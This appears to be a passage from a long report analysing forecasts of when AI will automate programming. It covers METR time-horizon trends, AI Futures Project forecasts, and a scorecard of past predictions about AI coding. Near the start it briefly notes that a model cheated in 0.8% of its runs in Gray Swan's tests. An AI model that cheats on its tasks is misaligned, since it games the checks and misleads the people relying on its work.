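| 50% | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| 99%, constant failure rate | 11.8 | May 2030 | September 2033 |
| 99%, κ = 0.6 | 15.8 | August 2031 | February 2036 |
| 99%, METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.8 | December 2031 | September 2036 |

All of these calculations assume that every kind of failure becomes rarer as the horizon grows, but some failures may not depend on task length. If a model cheats in 0.8% of its runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's tests, and the rate is the same for short and long tasks, cheating uses up most of a 1% failure allowance however long the horizon becomes.

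A 99% success rate on the first attempt is a stricter standard than most projects need. An agent that can retry until a good checker accepts its work may get by with a much lower rate. For example, Sumner estimated that the Bun port was three person-years of work, or roughly 6,000 hours. Agents finished it in May 2026, three months after the release of a model with a measured time horizon of 12 hours. They used a better model than that one, had thousands of tests and an expert who corrected their instructions, and could split the job into small pieces. So a time horizon isn't an upper limit on the size of a project, at least where people have already built the checks.

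### What counts as an automated coder

The best-known forecasts of when AI programmers will arrive come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has relied heavily on METR's measurements, which it called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

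The original forecast was for a "superhuman coder". As Briefly's *Forecast* summarises the definition, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has engineers. Each copy would match a top human programmer and work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The project's later forecasts are mostly for a somewhat lower standard, the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

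Neither definition mentions machine code. An AI company could decide that it no longer needs its engineers while every program it runs still goes through a compiler. Its AI would have to be good at GPU routines, because the company depends on them, but the company could reach that decision even if the AI were poor at device drivers or x86-64 encodings.

The forecasters each publish their own medians, dates they think are as likely to be too early as too late. Daniel Kokotajlo's are usually earlier than Eli Lifland's.

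| Published | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030; FutureSearch 2033 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029; Lifland early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028; Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

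Briefly reported the December forecast as February 2032, which is evidently Lifland's median. That date alone does not show that his co-author expected the Automated Coder more than two years sooner.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the original forecast but disagreed with its result. FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, with a median of 2033 and a range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Six months later it defended this "not-so-fast" view and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that what still held coding agents back was "actually making it work". A benchmark can show that a model completes a long task with a clear goal, but FutureSearch thought it would take much more work to get from there to an AI that could take over a whole engineering job.

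### The assumptions in the coder forecasts

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecast dates became more than a year earlier in April. METR had revised its test, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

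With these numbers, the formula gives a later date than Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. A working year is about 1,700 times as long, which is 10.7 doublings away. At four months each, those doublings would take until September 2029. Forecasters usually get an earlier date by assuming that the doubling time gets shorter.

Small, steady changes in the doubling time can move the forecast date by years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 10.7 doublings take 27 months instead of 43 and finish in May 2028. If each takes 10% more time, they take 71 months and finish around the start of 2032. (The 10% is only illustrative, because the project's model uses computing power rather than calendar time.) These cases are hard to tell apart in the available data, because they differ by only a few weeks over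 two or three doublings. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing only the parameter for how doubling times shrink or grow, one of 33 in the project's model, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The project's forecasters saw the problem too. In August AI Futures Project wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method based on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the method extrapolates uplift minus 1, but otherwise the formula is the same:

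time needed = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. This date depends far more on the present uplift than on the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Anthropic's staff put the present uplift at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but considers those figures too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A present uplift of 1.04 would push the date back to spring 2030.

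A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August blog update objected that speeding people up is not the same as working without them. Someone argued in reply that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair measure of how close it is to doing everything. But the objection is a good one. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, a company would work 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's target, but it would finish nothing without its engineers. The 5% could easily include deciding what a program should do or finding out why a device has frozen.

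The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests. Revenue is easy to measure, but as another reader pointed out, a company can sell more of the same AI without getting any closer to replacing programmers.

The close agreement between the three methods struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But the same person guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters say they may have chosen numbers that fit their existing views. The forecasts are also much more uncertain than the medians suggest. According to figures copied from the project's website, Kokotajlo's uplift method gives a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 90% chance by May 2031.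 His co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered its probability for January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

### November's jump to 2027

Less than three months after the August update, the forecasters concluded that their model's forecasts had been too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

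Their biggest single reason was a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

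They then kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, which assume less further acceleration or none, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, the crucial number here. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate still deserves weight, because METR saw the material and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. But the low end of its range, 1.3, is close to what the August model predicted, while the high end suggests that even February 2027 is too late. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that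 their modelling may contain errors.

Programmers would feel the effects before the milestone is reached, because research at an AI company is largely writing and running code. If the November forecast is right, a lack of general coding ability will not delay either Musk's binaries or Ghosh's translator for long.

### Whether low-level code follows the trend

METR's tasks involve software engineering and related work, and no comparable series of measurements appears to exist for machine code, drivers or binary translation. Anyone who applies the general trend to low-level code is assuming that AI's ability to write it improves at the same rate.

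Automatic checking is the best reason to think the trend extends to low-level code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Much low-level work is unusually easy to check this way. A computer can time an assembly routine, compare a translated program with the original or prove that two short sequences of instructions are equivalent, and it can do so thousands of times without a person. A company that wanted a model to write better machine code could generate almost unlimited practice tasks by running a compiler.

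The shortage of assembly in public code is therefore less serious than it appears, especially since reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples of every solution. Hardware limits are harder to overcome, because tests on a real device run at the device's speed, however fast the model is.

Unclear specifications are harder still. In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent much of their effort getting agents to prove the right things, which takes judgement. METR's November update included tasks that also require judgement. When models were asked to design new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal says OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own data.

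Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that these results did not surprise him. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides some evidence of the gap. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees.

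The effect of a lag depends on whether it stays constant or grows. If low-level work is ten times harder for AI than general coding but improves at the same rate, it stays 3.3 doublings behind, or 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. If it improves half as fast, the lag grows, and a target that general coding reaches in 20 months takes 40 from the same starting point. Writing optimised assembly for an existing function probably has a constant lag, and may have none. Writing firmware for a new device, with an incomplete manual and no emulator, seems more likely to have a growing one.

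Human time is also an odd unit for measuring the difficulty of machine code tasks. Someone decoding 13,700 binary digits by hand might need days to make one of Chacón Sartori's edits, while the same change takes a minute with the source code. If the tasks were rated by the time they take by hand in binary, Claude Opus 5.5 would have a long time horizon. But a long horizon on tasks that are slow for people only because the notation is awkward would reveal little about a model's ability to design a large program.

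### Why the trend may bend

The fast growth since 2024 coincides with a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of all computing power and became harder to scale up. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a company's total training budget by only 9% if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. If the doubling time was still 3.6 months in November 2026, the slowdown had not yet appeared in METR's measurements, though it could still come in 2027.

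Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers. Both compute and the number of researchers have grown far faster than the economy, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending indefinitely. AI that does research could make up for the shortfall in researchers, but it would still need computers for its experiments, so a shortage of chips or electricity could slow its research too.

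Money also matters when somebody uses the finished model. Suppose a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, and the cost of an attempt rises in proportion to the length of the task. A task one horizon long takes two attempts on average. In Ord's original model, a task three horizons long takes eight, and each costs three times as much. The total cost is therefore 12 times as high, while a person would cost only three times as much. With κ = 0.6, the longer task needs about four attempts and the total is roughly six times as high. Companies can cut these costs by stopping hopeless attempts early or dividing up the work. Even so, a model may be able to do a job for some time before it is cheaper than a programmer, and the formula gives only the date when it can do the job.

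The trend could also get steeper. If AI makes research at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, later models should arrive sooner than the old trend implies. But the 3.6-month doubling time probably already includes some of that speedup, so a forecaster who divides it by 1.7 would count that part twice.

Finally, companies or governments may choose to slow down. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, and the November post urges companies and governments to pause or pace development. A reader who wants to know when AI will actually reach a milestone has to add some time for a possible slowdown, and the time-horizon data doesn't help to decide how much.

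## How earlier predictions about AI coding turned out

People have forecast the end of programming since the 1950s, and several recent forecasts about AI coding have now reached their deadlines. A fair score uses the forecaster's own words and the latest date they allowed. If they didn't say how to judge the forecast, this section uses the most natural measurable reading. An event counts as early if it happened before the forecast date, and late if it happened afterwards or still hasn't happened. Some forecasts are too vague to call early or late.

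### Automatic programming, 1954 to 1985

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant having a computer produce the machine code that people had largely worked out by hand. In 1954, IBM's FORTRAN team predicted that FORTRAN, which became the first widely used high-level language, would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. By "coding" they meant turning a finished method into machine instructions. Programmers fiercely resisted FORTRAN at first, according to a history retold in *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM. After 1957 its compiler took over much of the coding, so that part of the forecast largely came true, but programmers still had to debug. Musk now expects compilers to disappear.

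Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1960 that the programming occupation was more likely to die out than to become powerful, because computers would program themselves. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to.

In his 1981 book *Application Development Without Programmers*, the consultant James Martin predicted that the people who needed software would build much of it themselves, using tools that generated reports and databases from simple descriptions. Spreadsheets later let millions of people do something similar, but companies kept hiring programmers. O'Reilly describes the same pattern on the web, where tools such as WordPress let people make sites without coding, but successful sites then became so complex that they needed separate front-end and back-end specialists.

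In 1985 the software researcher David Parnas objected that "automatic programming" had always been a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than people had before. When a tool took over one level of the work, programmers moved up to the next and the term moved with them. If Parnas is right, nobody can judge a forecast that programming will end until the forecaster explains what would still count as programming. Writing exact instructions for an agent might count. Agents do differ from older tools, though, because the ones that ported Bun found and fixed many mistakes, which FORTRAN didn't do for its users.

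### Welsh and the three years

Matt Welsh, a former Harvard computer scientist, has a reputation for predicting in 2023 that programming would end within three years. That three-year deadline comes from the introduction to The New Stack's article *Coding Sucks Anyway* (2023). The only dated forecast the article quotes from Welsh is much more modest. He saw no reason why GitHub Copilot, which then completed code as a programmer typed, shouldn't be able to write the rest of a source file from a few lines at the top "in a year or two, or maybe three".

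That prediction came true well before its February 2026 deadline, by which time agents were writing a 100,000-line C compiler. The version in the article's introduction did not come true, because people were still employed to write and direct software.

Welsh's larger claim was that language models would solve problems directly, with no program in between, much as a model can summarise an article although nobody could write down rules for doing it. A month before The New Stack's article, he explained in *Interview with Matt Welsh* (Farrow and Welsh, 2023) that this assumed progress over "the next, say, decade" and that he expected far less in the next couple of years. That forecast isn't due until about 2033.

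Welsh was running a start-up that would benefit if he was right, and some of his supporting arguments look weaker now. In the slides for his talk *Large language models and the end of programming* (2023), he argued that fifty years of research on programming languages had done nothing to make programming easier. In the interview he also doubted that Rust's strict compiler was worth the trouble for most start-ups. Sumner chose Rust for Bun because its compiler, a product of that research, gave the agents better feedback. Welsh was right about how much code models would write, but he didn't foresee how useful older programming tools would be to them.

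### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the most disputed forecast about AI coding on 10 March 2025. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

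Fortune (2025) described Amodei's prediction as one that "could kill thousands of jobs", and a photo caption omitted the "may" from his twelve-month forecast. He expected AI to take over the remaining tasks eventually, but gave no date.

He also didn't specify whose code he meant. For the whole software industry, the forecast clearly failed in September 2025. Microsoft sells coding tools and had good reason to use them, but that April its chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that AI had written "maybe 20 to 30 percent" of the code in the company's projects, according to Mauran's *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026*.

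A more generous reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested this reading about seven months after the forecast. It estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful line, including throwaway scripts, would bring AI's share across the company closer to 90%. Amodei had recently called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams", not uniformly.

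The best later figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fourteen months after the forecast, the official count still didn't show 90%. But Anthropic warns that its count misses some of Claude's work and that the remaining lines include code generated by other software. If Claude wrote exactly 80 of every 100 merged lines and other software generated 11, Claude's share of the lines written by a person or a model would be 80 out of 89, or about 90%. The forecast was late by any of these measures, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was eight months late or more.

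The twelve-month forecast is harder to score, because "may" allows for either outcome. AI was writing all of some programmers' code before the forecast was due. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny leads work on Claude Code, so he is far from a typical programmer.

The change in 2026 may have been larger across the industry than the company figures suggest. In February, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (recorded batches of code changes) at about 4%. But Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. The 2025 total averages about 19 million a week, or 7% of the later rate. If agents made most of the additional commits, AI was making around nine out of ten by the summer. Commits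 can be tiny or worthless, and ordinary automated scripts make them too, so this isn't strong evidence that Amodei's forecast has come true for the industry. It does suggest that, by some measures, he was wrong by about a year rather than decades.

### Code written and jobs replaced

AI's share of the code can rise greatly without people writing less. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, they merged 800 in 2026. With Claude writing 80% of those, people and other software still account for 160 lines a day, more than the 2024 total. People at Anthropic probably do type much less than they used to, but the 80% figure doesn't prove it.

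When AI writes 90% of the code, programmers become much less than ten times as productive, because writing code is only part of their job. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on design, meetings and finding faults. If AI did 90% of the writing instantly, it would save 36% of the week, and the programmer would get about 1.6 times as much done. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make programmers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

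Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, derives a higher estimate from the eightfold rise in merged code. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain.

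Job numbers are a less direct test of these predictions. Meta is a useful case because it has reported both productivity and staff numbers. In January 2026 its finance chief, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). In May the company announced about 8,000 job cuts. It still had more than 75,000 employees at the end of June, but that total included most of the people who were about to leave, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

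Meta's 8,000 job cuts covered all kinds of staff, and the company was also spending heavily on data centres, so the cuts don't show that AI had replaced 8,000 programmers. Even excluding severance, Meta's pay bill rose over the year because it had hired more technical people, especially AI specialists. Progress in AI coding may still affect jobs after a delay. Companies can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, and Salesforce's chief executive said in early 2025 that the company planned to hire no engineers that year because AI had raised productivity by 30%.

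### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He warned that it would be very expensive to run at first (Fortune, 2025). On an earnings call later that month, he said such an AI could be one of the most important innovations in history (Fortune, 2025).

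Whether Zuckerberg's forecast came true depends on which part of an engineer's job is tested. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, could often do what a mid-level engineer does on a clearly described task of an hour or two. But its 80% time horizon was under an hour, and a company expects a mid-level engineer to complete most tasks that take several days. The forecast can't be scored because Zuckerberg's "effectively" and "sort of" fit both readings.

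In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg made two forecasts that are easier to measure. At a Meta conference he suggested that AI would do half of the company's coding by 2026. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* reports the other, that AI would write most of the code within 12 to 18 months, or by October 2026. He said he meant AI that would take a goal, run tests, find problems and write better code than "the average very good person on the team", rather than autocomplete.

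Engadget accused him of moving the goalposts. The April version is still a better forecast, because Meta could check it by counting lines of code. The company doesn't appear to have published a count. Given Anthropic's figures and Meta's enthusiasm for agents, the share of Meta's code written by AI may well have passed half by October, but that is a guess.

In 2024 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, made a prediction that had no firm deadline and could not be proved wrong. He said it was "possible that most developers are not coding" in 24 months, "or some amount of time", according to Windows Central.

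### Researchers who expected slower progress

Some forecasts predicted progress years later than it came. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to write short, readable Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list. The median answer was about eight years, or 2024. GitHub Copilot could do this for many standard algorithms when it launched in 2021.

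Respondents to a larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues collectively gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Nobody seems to have run this exact test, and handling payments securely is harder than making the pages work. But agents that can write a C compiler or port a million lines of Bun can very probably do it already, about two years before the forecast date.

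Simple extrapolation also predicted slower progress than occurred. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to the time horizons of leading models released before coding agents became common, and found that eight later models all exceeded it, typically by a factor of 3.6. That is nearly two doublings, so at the old rate of seven months per doubling, the later models arrived about 13 months earlier than the trend predicted. The paper then extrapolated the faster recent trend, using models released up to April 2026, and projected a 50% horizon of one working week around December 2026. METR's November results put the best models at about that level, so this extrapolation succeeded, though over only eight months.

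### Forecasts of benchmark scores

SWE-bench Verified is the coding test with the most forecasts. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Its scores rose very fast, but forecasters still overestimated them for 2025.

The scenario *AI 2027* forecast that the best benchmark score would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, a few months after its publication. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, who graded their own work. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast 87% for the best agents at the beginning of 2026. The researchers used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They warned that the figure might be too low because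 their method ignored recent gains from letting models think for longer.

AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the end of 2025, and their median was 88%. The actual score was 80.9%. Epoch AI compared the survey's other forecasts with the results too:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | When people made forecasts | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55% (72% with OpenAI's o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
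| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 with o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were good on the whole. The closest this survey came to low-level code was RE-Bench, which includes speeding up a GPU kernel as one of its seven problems. The forecast for that benchmark was almost exact, though the result covers only five of the seven problems. The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Its starting figure was several months old, but a newer one would have reduced the error only slightly.

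The survey's forecast for SWE-bench, made about a year ahead, was too optimistic by a few months, which makes the miss look smaller than the gap in scores does. The survey predicted 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. The odds, meaning problems solved for each one failed, were therefore 4.2 to 1 instead of 7.3 to 1. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) estimates that the odds grow about 5.8-fold a year, a rate that would close this gap in a little under four months. By July 2026 the leading scores were 96% to 97%.

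All three SWE-bench forecasts were between 85% and 88%, and all were too high. The errors weren't independent, because forecasters in early 2025 had seen the same jump to 72% when OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI couldn't find a clear reason for the overestimates. Flawed questions probably didn't limit the score, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

*AI 2027* did worse overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that its measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind. The result for the time horizon depends on which forecast one grades. Progress was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

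### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial by METR shows that people can also misjudge how much AI is helping them while they use it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

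The developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and estimated how long they would need with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most developers used Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, the leading tools of the time. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

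In a trial of AI coding tools, developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterward they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The result applies to experts working on code they knew extremely well, where a model can help least, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. These limitations don't explain why the experts still thought afterwards that AI had saved them time.

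METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that tasks now took the original group 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR's trial used a coin toss to decide whether developers could use AI on a task, but by then many no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. It was also difficult to measure how long tasks took, because some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something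 else while they waited.

The original group forecast a 24% saving. This was wrong in early 2025, but it is well within the range for the later trial, so the forecast may have been about a year too early. Their belief that they had already saved 20% was a mistake, and it is a reason for caution about every survey in which programmers estimate their own gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

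### What the scores have in common

The table puts the main forecasts side by side. "Unclear" means that the wording or the available data doesn't allow a verdict.

| Forecast | Deadline | Test | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM team, 1954: FORTRAN virtually eliminates coding and debugging | None | Programmers stop doing both | Much less hand coding; debugging remains | Half right, no date |
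| Simon, 1965: machines can do any human work | 1985 | No occupation is beyond them | Nowhere near | Late |
| Martin, 1981: applications without programmers | None | Users replace programmers | Users build some software; the profession remains | Unclear |
| Researchers, 2016: AI writes simple Python algorithms | About 2024 | Readable, working code | 2021 | Early |
| Welsh, February 2023: Copilot completes a file from a few lines | February 2026 | A working source file | Agents write whole programs | Early |
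| Press version of Welsh: programming ends | February 2026 | People no longer write or direct software | They still do | Late |
| Researchers, 2023: AI builds a payment site | 2028 | A working site, without help | Very probably possible in 2026 | Early |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI is "a sort of mid-level engineer" | End of 2025 | None given | True of short tasks, not of the whole job | Unclear |
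| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Merged lines at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Late |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Merged lines at Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Unclear; "all" not reached |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI writes most code | October 2026 | Over half of Meta's lines | No published count | Unclear |
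| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Best score | 74.5% | Late |
| Survey, early 2025: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | Best score | 80.9% | Late by a few months |
| Survey, early 2025: 62% on Cybench | End of 2025 | Best score | 82% | Early |
| Developers, 2025: AI saves 24% of their time | Immediate | Timed tasks | 19% more time | Wrong direction |

The accuracy of a forecast depended more on the kind of claim than on how optimistic the forecaster was about AI. Predictions of test scores a year ahead were usually off by months. Predictions about AI's share of code got the direction right but the dates too early, and the measured share depends on how it is counted. Every dated prediction that a whole occupation would disappear has failed so far. Such predictions require much more to happen, because a model can write nearly all the code while people still decide what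 it should do and take responsibility for the result. Musk's forecast about binaries combines a claim about what AI can do with a claim about what people will give up, and claims of the second kind have been less accurate.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters did better when they had a recent score to start from and a precise question written by someone else. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, many respondents reasoned from how hard the test sounded instead of extending the trend in scores.

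Company leaders made the claims that are hardest to score. They also know things outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models perform, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Amodei was right about the direction when many programmers thought 90% was absurd. But leaders also sell the product, and Amodei declared success before the company's own count supported it. In a later interview with Patel, a podcaster, he judged that AI had progressed about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is respectable for a forecast made in 2019, but it is longer than the entire period covered by a six-month forecast.

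Famous forecasts don't give a reliable success rate because they are a biased sample. Suppose people make 1,000 forecasts, of which 300 fail. If half of the failures become well known because they are embarrassing, but only 5% of the successes do, the public remembers 150 failures and 35 successes. The failure rate then looks like 81% instead of 30%. Companies create the opposite bias when they repeat the forecasts that came true. The AI Digest survey avoids much of this bias because it fixed its questions in advance and counted every answer. But all of its results come from a single year, so one unexpected model release could have moved several of them together.
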